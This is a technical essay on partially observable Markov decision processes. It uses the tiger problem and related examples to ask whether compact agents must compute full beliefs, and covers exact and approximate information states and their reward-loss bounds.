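# What a minimal policy must remember: approximate information states, bisimulation and full beliefs

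## Beliefs, histories and the claim that simple agents compute beliefs

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that cannot see the state of the world it acts in. At each step the agent picks an action, the world moves at random to a new state, and the agent receives a reward and a noisy observation of that state. Researchers in operations research, control theory and artificial intelligence have studied these problems since the 1960s, with applications from machine maintenance to robot navigation. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) compares the agent to a frog jumping between lily pads in fog, no longer sure which pad it is on.

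An agent in this position has to remember something. It could store everything it has seen and done, but that record grows without limit. The standard alternative is to keep a belief, which is the probability of each hidden state given the record. An agent that does this correctly can act as well as any agent could. Some people conclude that a simple agent that performs well must be computing beliefs internally. That depends on whether it could perform as well by remembering something smaller than the belief.

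### The model and the Bayes filter

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines a POMDP by finite sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to state $s'$. $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability that the agent then observes $o$. $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward.

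The history $h_t = (a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$ is everything the agent has done and observed up to time $t$. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every possible history, and its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards, $\mathbb{E}\left(\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value of any policy. An agent that remembers its whole history gains nothing by randomising (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024, *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*), so its policy can be a deterministic function from histories to actions.

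The latest observation alone is usually a poor guide. A robot that reacted only to what is in front of it would do the same thing at every corridor junction that looks the same. The belief is the usual remedy. It is the posterior distribution

$$b(s) = \Pr(s \mid b_0, h_t),$$

where $b_0$ is the distribution the agent starts from. It has one entry per hidden state, however long the agent has been running. The agent also never has to go back over its history to compute it, because the Bayes filter turns the old belief $b$ into the new belief $b'$ after each action $a$ and observation $o$:

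$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each new state by adding up the chances of arriving there from every state the world might have been in. The factor $O$ then weights each new state by how probable it makes the observation, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through an example with a corridor of four cells. The third cell is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move goes the wrong way one time in ten, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with probability one third on each of the three identical cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief is now 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, these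 probabilities are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent now has good reason to think it is in cell 4, at the east end, although no observation has distinguished that cell from cells 1 and 2.

The filter requires the true $T$ and $O$. It also requires the agent's past actions, but not the rule the agent used to choose them. Sinha and Mahajan consider the need for the true $T$ and $O$ a serious limitation, since an agent that is still learning how its world works has no correct model to put into the formula.

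### Why the belief is enough

Monahan credits Striebel with proving that the belief suffices for a wide class of control problems, and dates the work of Åström and Aoki to about the same time. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, turned the problem into one with no hidden state. Bowyer (2021), in *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)*, restates the theorem as saying that controlling a process with incomplete information is equivalent to controlling a fully observed process whose states are probability distributions over the original states. The observations therefore affect the optimal action only through the belief.

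The argument is short. The expected reward of an action is $\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, which depends on the history only through $b$. The same holds for the probability of each next observation, and the filter gives the next belief from $b$, $a$ and $o$. Now work backwards from the end. With one decision left, the best action depends on $b$ alone. If the best achievable value with $k$ decisions left depends on $b$ alone, then so does the value with $k+1$ left, because it is an immediate reward plus a discounted average over next beliefs. With an unlimited future and discounting, the same reasoning leads to the equation

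$$V(b) = \max_a \Big\{ \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a,b)\, V(b'_{a,o}) \Big\},$$

where $b'_{a,o}$ is the belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. An agent that picks the maximising action at every step is optimal.

Smallwood and Sondik (1973) showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that $V$ is piecewise linear and convex when finitely many decisions are left. A conditional plan specifies a first action and a further plan for each observation that might follow. If the plan has expected value $\alpha(s)$ from each state $s$, then its value from belief $b$ is $\sum_s b(s)\alpha(s)$, which is linear in $b$. $V$ is the maximum of finitely many of these linear functions, so it is piecewise linear and convex. Each linear piece covers a region of beliefs where a single plan is best, and an agent anywhere in that region could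 follow the plan to its end without updating its belief again. This suggests that an optimal agent may not need to tell all beliefs apart.

### The tiger problem

In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Listening gives a reward of −1 and a report of the tiger's side that is right 85 percent of the time. Opening the door with the prize gives a reward of 10, and opening the door with the tiger gives −100. After either door opens, the tiger moves to a random side and the problem starts again. We use a discount factor of 0.95.

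Listening does not move the tiger, so the Bayes filter reduces to multiplying odds. The agent starts at even odds. Each report of "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or 17/3, and each report of "right" divides them by the same number. If $k$ is the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports since the last reset, then

$$\Pr(\text{tiger left}) = \frac{1}{1 + (3/17)^k}.$$

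The agent's posterior depends only on the number of "left" reports minus the number of "right" reports, not on their order or total number. One report of "left" gives the agent the same posterior as six of "left" and five of "right". If $p$ is this posterior, the immediate expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is $10p - 100(1-p)$.

| Net count of "left" reports | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of opening the right door |
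| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The table also shows that an agent can discard too much information. The tiger's most likely position is the same at counts of 1 and 2, but an agent with one decision left should listen at a count of 1, for a reward of −1, and open the door at a count of 2. An agent that remembered only the most likely position could not tell these cases apart. Kaelbling and colleagues give this as the reason for keeping degrees of uncertainty in the belief.

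### Sufficient, necessary, minimal

A statistic is any function of the history. It is sufficient for control if an agent can always choose an optimal action from it. It is necessary if an agent could compute it from every sufficient statistic, so every optimal agent must carry it in some form. A statistic that is both sufficient and necessary is minimal.

Sufficiency by itself is a weak property. The whole history is sufficient, and so, under the definition, is the optimal action, since it is also a function of the history. But a memory that held only "listen", "open left" or "open right" would not work in the tiger problem. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best rule in their version is to open a door once one side leads by two reports. If the memory holds only "listen" and a report of "left" comes in, the agent cannot tell whether left now leads by one report or two. A usable memory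 must also contain enough information for the agent to update it, which is one of the two conditions in the definition of an information state.

The belief also passes this test. The classical theorems prove that it is sufficient but not that it is necessary, and the literature is easy to misread on this point. Monahan wrote that the belief "summarizes all of the information necessary for making decisions", which means that an agent needs nothing from the history beyond the belief, but leaves open whether it needs everything in the belief. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) calls the belief "lossless", which is also easy to misread. An agent can perform as well with the belief as with the full history, but the belief does not preserve the whole history. In the tiger problem, for example, it omits the order of the reports.

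Under some definitions, a sufficient information state must contain enough to recover the belief. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) calls an information state sufficient only if it gives the same posterior over hidden states as the complete history, so nothing smaller than the belief can qualify. This definition suits state estimation, but an agent that only has to earn reward has no reason to meet it.

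*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) describes the classical results as constructive, meaning they show that an optimal controller can be a function of the belief, but not that every optimal controller must be one.

### The claim and its gap

The inference from good performance to beliefs gets its pull from a comparison with lookup tables. An agent could play the tiger problem from a table with one row for each sequence of reports, but twenty reports in a row already make more than a million sequences. The Bayes filter replaces the table with a line of arithmetic. If something limits the agent's size, the table has to go, and the filter looks like the obvious thing to put in its place. In steps, the argument runs:

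1. Beliefs suffice. Some optimal policy computes the belief and chooses its action from that.
2. Memory or program length is scarce, so whatever produces the agent favours compressed policies over ones that store or tabulate whole histories.
3. Therefore a compressed policy that performs well computes beliefs.

The third step does not follow from the first two. Step 1 describes one way of being optimal, and step 2 gives a reason to prefer small policies to large ones. Step 3 also requires the premise that no statistic smaller than the belief supports equally good action. If a smaller one exists, step 2 counts against the conclusion, because the same pressure toward small policies that removed the table would also remove the unused parts of the belief.

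An optimal policy behaves as if it consulted a belief, but this does not show that the agent computes one. If ties are broken consistently, the policy can be written as a function of the belief, but this describes only which actions follow which histories, not what the agent computes in between. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, makes the same distinction about an older theorem on control and models. He strengthens the conclusion from "equivalent to" to "must" only by adding a condition on how varied the agent's later decisions are.

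A modified tiger problem shows how wide the gap can be. Its hidden state also includes ten binary variables, which can be pictured as ten lamps behind the doors, each on or off. The lamps are independent of the tiger, of one another and of anything the agent does, and they do not affect the reward. At every step the agent receives a noisy reading of each lamp along with its usual observation. The lamps are nuisance variables, meaning parts of the hidden state that affect neither the reward nor the parts of the state that do.

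The problem now has $2 \times 2^{10} = 2{,}048$ hidden states, so a full belief is a list of 2,048 probabilities. An agent that starts from a uniform belief and listens once can end up with any of 2,048 different full beliefs, one for each combination of readings, while the net count of tiger reports can only be +1 or −1. The lamp readings carry no information about the tiger, and no reward depends on the lamps, so the two-state posterior still determines an optimal action.

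Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999) note in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe them, and that human analysts often build models by hand that leave out features that look irrelevant. An analyst would leave out the lamps, for example. An agent that receives raw observations has no analyst to do this, so what it keeps depends on the rewards in its task and the penalty on memory use.

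A defender of the claim has two replies. The first is that 2,048 overstates how much the agent must store. Because the variables are independent, the agent can store the full belief as eleven separate probabilities, one for the tiger and one for each lamp. This is correct and saves a lot of memory, but the ten lamp probabilities still never change an action. They take up memory and also make the program longer, since the filter needs a rule for how each lamp behaves and how reliable its reading is.

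The second reply is better. The count $k$ and the posterior over the tiger's location determine each other exactly, so an agent that keeps the count is still keeping a belief in another form. The lamps therefore refute only the claim that simple agents compute full beliefs. They don't refute the narrower claim that a compressed agent computes the posterior over the parts of the state that are relevant to reward. The rule of opening a door at a lead of two weakens that claim too, because an agent that follows the rule from a fresh start never has to represent a count of 3.

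## What an exact information state must keep and what it can drop

In the tiger problem with ten lamps, the agent seems to need only the probability that the tiger is on the left. It would be better to test whether that probability is enough directly than to solve the problem with all 2,048 states and then look for parts of the belief that never mattered. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) provides such a test. It treats the world as a black box that takes in actions and returns observations and rewards, so its definition of an information state does not mention hidden states.

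### The two conditions

Let $\sigma_t$ be a function that compresses the history $h_t$ into a value $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$. The statistic $z$ is an information state if it meets two conditions at every time, after every history and for every action:

$$\text{(P1)}\quad \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t, a_t] = \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t, a_t]$$

$$\text{(P2)}\quad \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

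P1 means that, given $z_t$, the rest of the history cannot improve a forecast of the next reward. P2 means the same for a forecast of the statistic's next value.

P2 is not enough on its own. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) point out that a constant memory satisfies it, since a memory that never changes is perfectly predictable. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) describes a less trivial failure, in which the best action depends on a feature that the agent can neither control nor predict. Suppose a screen shows the result of a fresh coin toss before each step, and the coin determines which of two buttons gives a reward. A constant memory satisfies P2, but an agent with that memory can only guess which button to press. P1 rules out this memory because the expected reward of each button depends on the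 coin.

P1 alone fails in a different way. Suppose an agent sees a four-digit code, walks down a corridor for ten steps without any reward, and then earns a reward for typing the code into a keypad. A statistic that is blank in the corridor and equals the code at the keypad predicts every reward correctly. But nobody could predict its value at the keypad from the blank before it, so it violates P2. To satisfy both conditions, the statistic must contain the code throughout the corridor.

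### Why the agent loses nothing

The main theorem is that an agent can plan with $z$ alone and do as well as an agent that plans with its whole history. Take a problem that ends after step $T$. Let $Q_t(h_t,a_t)$ be the expected total reward from time $t$ onwards if the agent takes action $a_t$ now and acts optimally afterwards, and let $V_t(h_t)$ be the largest of these values over all actions. Then

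$$Q_t(h_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) \mid h_t, a_t].$$

Now define a second set of values in the same way, but from $z$ only:

$$\bar Q_t(z_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t, a_t], \qquad \bar V_t(z_t) = \max_a \bar Q_t(z_t,a).$$

Subramanian and colleagues prove by working backwards from the end that the two sets of values agree. After step $T$ there are no more rewards, so both are zero. Now suppose they agree at time $t+1$, so that $V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) = \bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1})$ for every history. Then

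$$\begin{aligned} Q_t(h_t,a_t) &= \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] + \mathbb{E}[\bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid h_t,a_t] \\ &= \mathbb{E}[r_t \mid z_t,a_t] + \mathbb{E}[\bar V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid z_t,a_t] \\ &= \bar Q_t(z_t,a_t). \end{aligned}$$

The first line uses the supposition. In the second line, we can replace $h_t$ with $z_t$ in the reward term because of P1. We can do the same in the other term because $\bar V_{t+1}$ depends only on $z_{t+1}$, whose distribution is determined by $z_t$ and $a_t$ under P2. Taking the maximum over actions gives $V_t(h_t) = \bar V_t(z_t)$, and we can then repeat the argument for $t-1$.

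A policy that always picks an action with the highest $\bar Q_t$ is therefore optimal among all policies, including those that use the entire history. Sinha and Mahajan state the discounted infinite-horizon version, where the equation for the optimal value is the one for beliefs with $z$ in place of $b$. The classical result about beliefs is a special case, since the belief satisfies P1 and P2.

This proof uses observations only through their effect on $z_{t+1}$. If two observations lead to the same $z_{t+1}$, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart or know which is more likely.

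### Updating the memory and predicting observations

P2 can be awkward to check directly, so Subramanian and colleagues also give a pair of conditions that together imply it:

$$\text{(P2a)}\quad z_{t+1} = \varphi_t(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$$

$$\text{(P2b)}\quad \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t) = \Pr(o_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$$

P2a requires that the agent can update the statistic from its old value, the action and the new observation. P2b requires that the statistic predicts the next observation as accurately as the whole history does. If both hold, $z_t$ and $a_t$ determine the probability of each observation, and each observation leads to a known $z_{t+1}$. Adding up the probabilities of the observations that lead to a given $z_{t+1}$ gives the probability of that value, as P2 requires. The belief satisfies both conditions because the Bayes filter is its update rule and the filter's denominator is its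 prediction of the next observation.

Satisfying P1 and P2 does not guarantee P2b. In an example from Subramanian and colleagues, the agent sees the whole state, which has two parts. Given the agent's action, the parts evolve independently, and the reward depends only on the first. The first part alone satisfies P1 and P2, but P2b would also require it to predict the second, because the agent observes both. They compare this to the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent that seeks out whatever it cannot yet predict can keep watching a television that shows random images.

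P2b brings nuisance variables back because it applies to all observations, whether or not they relate to reward. The nuisance variables that require memory are those whose past helps to predict their future. If the second part were fresh noise at each step, its probabilities would be the same after every history, and predicting it would take no memory.

The difference between the two definitions is easy to miss. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2020) called them equivalent in the abstract of their preprint, although the body contained the two-part counterexample. The published abstract omits the word "equivalent".

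Any agent with limited memory needs P2a to keep that memory up to date. This requirement has nothing to do with predicting irrelevant things, and P2 does not guarantee it. Suppose an agent sees two fair random bits, one after the other, and then earns a reward for saying whether they were the same. A statistic that is blank after the first bit and reads "same" or "different" after the second satisfies P1. It also satisfies P2, because "same" and "different" are equally likely whatever the first bit was. It is therefore an information state, and the theorem applies to it. But an agent whose memory was blank after the first bit could not work out the next value from the second bit alone.

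This example contradicts a proposition in the appendix of Ni and colleagues' paper that P2 implies P2a. They infer an independence from a causal diagram, but in the example the independence holds because the bits are fair, and it disappears once the agent has seen the second bit. Little else in their paper depends on the proposition, since they assume P2a throughout. Sinha and Mahajan avoid the problem by starting from a memory with an update rule and then asking whether it satisfies P1 and P2. Their version, which requires P1, P2 and P2a but not P2b, is the right one for deciding what an agent has to remember.

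P2a also matters when an agent needs to predict observations. Ni and colleagues note that when the state is hidden, a statistic can predict the next observation perfectly and still fail to predict the one after that. An update rule prevents this, because it uses each predicted observation to compute the statistic's next value, which then predicts the following observation. P1 and P2 alone are enough to predict rewards any number of steps ahead, given the actions.

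*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) uses the more demanding conditions to derive step-by-step value equations for a wide range of objectives, including some that penalise risk. It assumes an updatable statistic that predicts the next observation (the belief is one example) and a further statistic for whatever the scoring rule depends on, such as the running discount $\gamma^t$. P1 covers only the average reward, so an information state may merge a safe bet with a risky one that has the same average. An agent that dislikes risk would need to tell the two apart, but P1 and P2 are enough for an agent that maximises expected reward.

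### What the known examples leave out

Subramanian and colleagues collect examples of information states from several decades of control theory. Some discard information that the belief contains, while others only store the belief in a more convenient form.

An exact information state can discard information when part of the state is irrelevant. The two-part state above is a simple case. More generally, the second part may also respond to the first, as a café might fill up when the queue next door is long. If the agent can see the queue and the café never affects the queue or the reward, the length of the queue is an information state, so the agent can forget the café.

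Symmetry allows a different saving. Suppose an instrument drifts one unit up or down at each step with equal probability. The agent sees the error $s$, pays a cost equal to its distance from zero, and can pay a fee to reset it to zero. The positions $3$ and $-3$ cost the same, and from either one the next distance is 2 or 4 with equal probability. More generally, suppose the rewards satisfy $r(s,a) = r(-s,a)$ and the transitions satisfy

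$$\Pr(s' \mid s,a) = \Pr(-s' \mid -s,a).$$

Then the probability that the next distance is $x$ is the same from $s$ as from $-s$, because flipping every sign only swaps the two ways of reaching that distance. The absolute value $|s|$ therefore satisfies P1 and P2. It does not satisfy P2b, since the next reading is 2 or 4 from position $3$ but $-2$ or $-4$ from position $-3$. The agent can drop the sign of its position even though its position determines its costs, so an information state doesn't have to keep everything about a relevant variable.

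Linear-quadratic-Gaussian control looks like a bigger saving than it is. In these problems the state moves linearly, all the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is a quadratic function of state and action. The belief is a bell curve, or its equivalent in several dimensions, and the mean of that curve is an information state. The agent seems to have thrown away its uncertainty. But for a single state variable with posterior mean $m_t$ and variance $v_t$, the expected square is

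$$\mathbb{E}[s_t^2 \mid h_t] = m_t^2 + v_t,$$

and $v_t$ depends on the noise levels and the time, not on what the agent has observed. Anyone who knows the model can calculate the variance in advance. The mean and the time together fix the entire belief, so the agent has discarded nothing.

Machine maintenance is a similar example. A machine wears down at random through $n$ states, and production costs rise as it does. At each step the agent can keep the machine running or pay to stop and inspect it, and after an inspection it can repair or replace the machine. Between inspections the agent learns nothing about the wear. Subramanian and colleagues give the pair $(s_\tau, t-\tau)$ as an information state. Here $\tau$ is the time of the last inspection, $s_\tau$ is the state in which the agent left the machine after that inspection, and $t-\tau$ is the time since then.

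This pair determines the belief, because the starting state determines the probabilities of wear over $t-\tau$ steps. But the agent can maintain the pair without knowing those probabilities, by remembering one state and counting steps, whereas the Bayes filter needs the transition probabilities at every step. Subramanian and colleagues point out that an agent that did not know how fast the machine wears could use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best action for each pair. Such an agent could act optimally without computing a belief, even though an outside observer who knew the wear rates could compute the belief from the agent's memory. Saying that the agent "has" a belief could therefore mean either that its memory determines one or that the agent calculates one.

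A problem is not guaranteed to have an information state smaller than the belief, and Subramanian and colleagues leave open whether general models have one. Some natural shortcuts fail. One, mentioned by Sinha and Mahajan and common in reinforcement learning, is to remember only the last few observations and actions. In the original tiger problem, a memory of the last two reports cannot distinguish "right, left, left" from "left, left, left". The net count of "left" reports is 1 for the first sequence and 3 for the second, so the expected payoff of opening the right-hand door is −6.5 after the first and +9.4 after the second. The memory therefore violates P1, and a longer window fails in the same way on longer sequences.

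### From beliefs to actions in four steps

Ni and colleagues rank these properties by strength. They call a statistic self-predictive if it satisfies P1 and P2. An observation-predictive statistic, which satisfies P1, P2a and P2b, is always self-predictive. By the theorem above, a self-predictive statistic determines the optimal value $Q^*(h,a)$ of every action $a$, which is the expected return from taking $a$ after $h$ and acting optimally from then on. These values determine an optimal action. None of these implications can be reversed, as the last column shows.

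| Property | What the statistic must determine | Histories it may merge that the row above must separate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation-predictive | Expected reward, next observation and its own update | |
| Self-predictive (an information state) | Expected reward and the distribution of its own next value | Same tiger reports, different lamp readings |
| Sufficient for optimal values | $Q^*(h,a)$ for every action | A payment of 95 now, a payment of 100 one step later |
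| Sufficient for optimal actions | One best action | Net counts of 0 and 1 in the tiger problem |

The third row compares a payment of 95 now with a payment of 100 at the next step, which have the same present value under a discount factor of 0.95. If the agent's actions don't affect either payment, a statistic that records only optimal values can merge the two cases. But this statistic violates P1 because it doesn't predict the reward at the current step. It also violates P2, because the optimal value one step later is 0 in one case and 100 in the other, and the merged value can't be used to predict which.

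Ni and colleagues prove that these two failures have to come together. If a statistic satisfies P2 and determines the optimal values, then it also satisfies P1, because the expected reward is whatever remains after subtracting the future from the total:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] = Q^*(z_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(z_{t+1},a') \mid z_t,a_t\big].$$

An information state therefore differs from a mere record of optimal values in that it can be used to predict the next information state. In practice, a learning algorithm that already estimates values does not need a separate model of rewards.

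Ni and colleagues use "belief abstraction" as another name for observation-predictive statistics, but the full belief can contain more than such a statistic does. Suppose a sealed box behind the doors records where the tiger was in every earlier round, and its contents never affect an observation or a reward. The full belief has to track those contents because the agent's old reports are evidence about them, while an observation-predictive statistic can ignore them. Subramanian and colleagues cite a definition by Adlakha and others (2012) that also requires an information state to predict the hidden state, so a statistic that ignores the box would not qualify.

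### The tiger with lamps

Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the tiger is on the left. Suppose the ten lamps never change and each lamp reading is correct 15 times out of 16.

The expected reward is $110p - 100$ for opening the right-hand door, $10 - 110p$ for opening the left-hand door, and −1 for listening. None of these depends on the lamps, so $p$ satisfies P1. If the agent listens, it hears "left" with probability $0.15 + 0.7p$, and the report multiplies or divides the odds by 17/3. If it opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the report after opening a door is pure chance, so the next value of $p$ is 0.5. The current $p$ and the action therefore always determine the distribution of the next $p$, which is P2. The agent can also update $p$ without looking at the lamps, which is P2a.

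P2b fails badly. Suppose the agent has listened once from a fresh start and heard "left", so that $p$ is 0.85 whatever the lamps read. The probability that all ten lamps will read "on" next time is about 29 percent if they all read "on" now, and about one in two billion if they all read "off" now.

Fixing this failure requires the full belief. If $q$ is the posterior probability that a particular lamp is on, then its next reading is "on" with probability $1/16 + 7q/8$. Different values of $q$ give different predictions, so a statistic that satisfies P2b must determine $q$ for every lamp. It must also determine $p$ to predict the tiger reports. These eleven numbers determine the full belief, so in this problem a statistic can predict the observations if and only if it determines the full belief.

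P1 also limits what an information state can drop. Since $110p - 100$ is different for every value of $p$, no statistic that satisfies P1 can merge two histories with different tiger posteriors. Every information state in this problem therefore determines $p$, whether it stores $p$ itself, the net count of reports or something else. This supports the narrower claim that a compressed agent tracks the posterior over the parts of the state that matter for reward, but only for agents whose memory is an information state. The conditions apply after every history and for every action, including histories in which the agent keeps listening when it should have opened a door, so an agent that only has to carry out one good policy may need to remember less.

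### When a lamp becomes a clue

The lamps were safe to ignore because they had no connection to the tiger. Now suppose the first lamp is on with probability 0.9 when the tiger is on the left and 0.1 when it is on the right, and its setting is drawn again with each new tiger position. The lamp still affects neither the reward nor the tiger.

A single reading of "on" now has probability

$$0.9 \times \tfrac{15}{16} + 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.85$$

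if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right, so it carries exactly as much weight as one report of "left". Suppose the agent listens once from a fresh start and hears "left". If the lamp reads "on", the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.970, and opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of +6.7. If the lamp reads "off", the two pieces of evidence cancel, the probability is 0.5, and the expected payoff is −45. The net count of tiger reports is 1 either way, so the count no longer satisfies P1. An agent with one decision left should open the door in one case and listen in the other.

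Using the lamp to improve the estimate of $p$ and then forgetting the lamp does not work either. Suppose one agent heard "left" and read "off", while another heard "right" and read "on". Both have $p = 0.5$. Both then listen again, hear "left" and read "on". The probability that the tiger is on the left becomes 0.970 for the agent that had read "off" before, because its two lamp readings cancel and it has two reports of "left". For the other agent it becomes only 0.896, because its two tiger reports cancel and even certainty that the lamp is on could not raise the probability above 0.9. The same $p$ and the same observation lead to different new values of $p$, so $p$ violates P2a. It also violates P2, since no outcome of the second listen could bring the agent that had read "on" to 0.970.

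The agent has to keep either the joint distribution of the tiger and the first lamp, which covers four states, or two counts that carry the same information. It can still drop the other nine lamps.

The café by the queue was more crowded when the queue was long, but the agent could ignore the café because it could see the queue. If the queue were hidden, a crowded café would be evidence of a long queue. Under partial observability, then, the agent can safely forget a variable only if the variable has no effect on rewards or on the things that produce them, and observing it reveals nothing about those things that the agent would not otherwise know.

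## How much reward an approximate information state can lose

In the last version of the tiger problem, the first lamp was strong evidence about the tiger, so the agent had to remember it. Suppose instead that the lamp is very weak evidence, on with probability 0.51 when the tiger is on the left and 0.49 when it is on the right. An exact information state must still track the lamp, since every reading slightly changes the expected payoff of each door. But even knowing the lamp's setting for certain would change the agent's probability for the tiger's location by only about one percentage point. That changes the expected payoff of opening a door by about 1.1, when payoffs range from −100 to 10.

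It seems reasonable for the agent to forget the lamp and keep only the net count of tiger reports. The theory of approximate information states gives an upper bound on how much reward the agent can lose by doing this.

### Two errors and a distance

Subramanian and colleagues attach a small model to the statistic $z_t = \sigma_t(h_t)$. The model consists of a function $\hat r(z,a)$, which estimates the next reward, and a distribution $\hat P(\cdot \mid z,a)$, which estimates the statistic's next value. The statistic is an approximate information state, or AIS, with errors $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ if the following hold after every history and for every action:

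$$\text{(AP1)}\quad \big|\,\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] - \hat r(z_t,a_t)\,\big| \le \varepsilon$$

$$\text{(AP2)}\quad d\big(\Pr(z_{t+1}\in\cdot \mid h_t,a_t),\ \hat P(\cdot \mid z_t,a_t)\big) \le \delta$$

If both errors are zero, these are the exact conditions P1 and P2.

The symbol $d$ stands for a distance between probability distributions, and there is a choice of which to use. Subramanian and colleagues allow any distance of the form

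$$d(\mu,\nu) = \sup_{f \in \mathfrak F} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_\mu f - \mathbb{E}_\nu f\,\big|,$$

where $\mathfrak F$ is some set of test functions. Two distributions are close if no function in the set has very different averages under them.

If $\mathfrak F$ contains all functions with values between −1 and 1, then $d$ is the total variation distance, $\sum_z |\mu(z)-\nu(z)|$. This is twice the usual definition, so it ranges from 0 to 2. If $\mathfrak F$ contains the functions that change by at most one unit per unit of distance, then $d$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

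Total variation and Wasserstein distances can be very different for the same prediction error. Suppose the memory holds the posterior $p$, and the model predicts that its next value will be exactly 0.85 when it will be 0.86. The total variation distance is 2, the largest possible, because the two distributions have no value in common, but the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01. Total variation suits memories that take a few separate values, and Wasserstein is the better fit when they hold continuous quantities.

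For the agent that ignores the weak lamp, $\varepsilon$ is about 1.1. An error of 0.01 in $p$ shifts the probability of each tiger report by 0.007, so $\delta$ is about 0.014 in total variation.

### From one-step errors to lost reward

The agent plans with its model as if the model were exact. In a problem that ends after step $T$, it computes

$$\hat Q_t(z,a) = \hat r(z,a) + \sum_{z'} \hat P(z' \mid z,a)\,\hat V_{t+1}(z'), \qquad \hat V_t(z) = \max_a \hat Q_t(z,a),$$

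and always takes an action with the highest $\hat Q_t$. Subramanian and colleagues prove that these values differ from the true optimal values by at most $\alpha_t$, where $\alpha_{T+1} = 0$ and

$$\alpha_t = \varepsilon + \rho(\hat V_{t+1})\,\delta + \alpha_{t+1}.$$

The factor $\rho(\hat V)$ converts an error in probabilities into an error in value. For total variation it is half the span of $\hat V$ (its largest value minus its smallest). For Wasserstein distance it is the steepest slope of $\hat V$. The agent's policy loses at most $2\alpha_t$ compared with the best policy that uses the whole history.

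The proof has three steps. The first splits the error in $\hat Q_t$ into three parts:

$$\begin{aligned} |Q_t(h_t,a_t) - \hat Q_t(z_t,a_t)| \le{}& \big|\mathbb{E}[r_t \mid h_t,a_t] - \hat r(z_t,a_t)\big| \\ &+ \mathbb{E}\big[\,|V_{t+1}(h_{t+1}) - \hat V_{t+1}(z_{t+1})|\,\big|\, h_t,a_t\big] \\ &+ \Big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_{t+1}(z_{t+1}) \mid h_t,a_t] - \sum_{z'}\hat P(z' \mid z_t,a_t)\hat V_{t+1}(z')\Big|. \end{aligned}$$

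The second step bounds each part, working backwards from the end of the problem. The first part is at most $\varepsilon$ by AP1. The middle part is at most $\alpha_{t+1}$, because the result already holds one step later. The last part is the difference between the averages of one function under two distributions, so it is at most $\rho(\hat V_{t+1})\delta$ by AP2.

The third step uses the bound on the error in values to bound the loss of reward. Within the model, $\hat V_t$ is the value of the policy the agent follows, so the same argument shows that the policy's true value is within $\alpha_t$ of $\hat V_t$. The optimal value is also within $\alpha_t$ of $\hat V_t$, so the policy's true value is at most $2\alpha_t$ below the optimal value.

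With discounting and an unlimited future, the one-step errors form a geometric series and the bound becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{\varepsilon + \gamma\,\rho(\hat V)\,\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

### How loose the bound is

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, so no policy can earn more than 20 in total. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01 and $\delta$ be 0.02 in total variation, which means that the model misplaces one percent of the probability at each step. The span of $\hat V$ is at most 20, so $\rho(\hat V)$ is at most 10 and

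$$\alpha \le \frac{0.01 + 0.95 \times 10 \times 0.02}{0.05} = 4.$$

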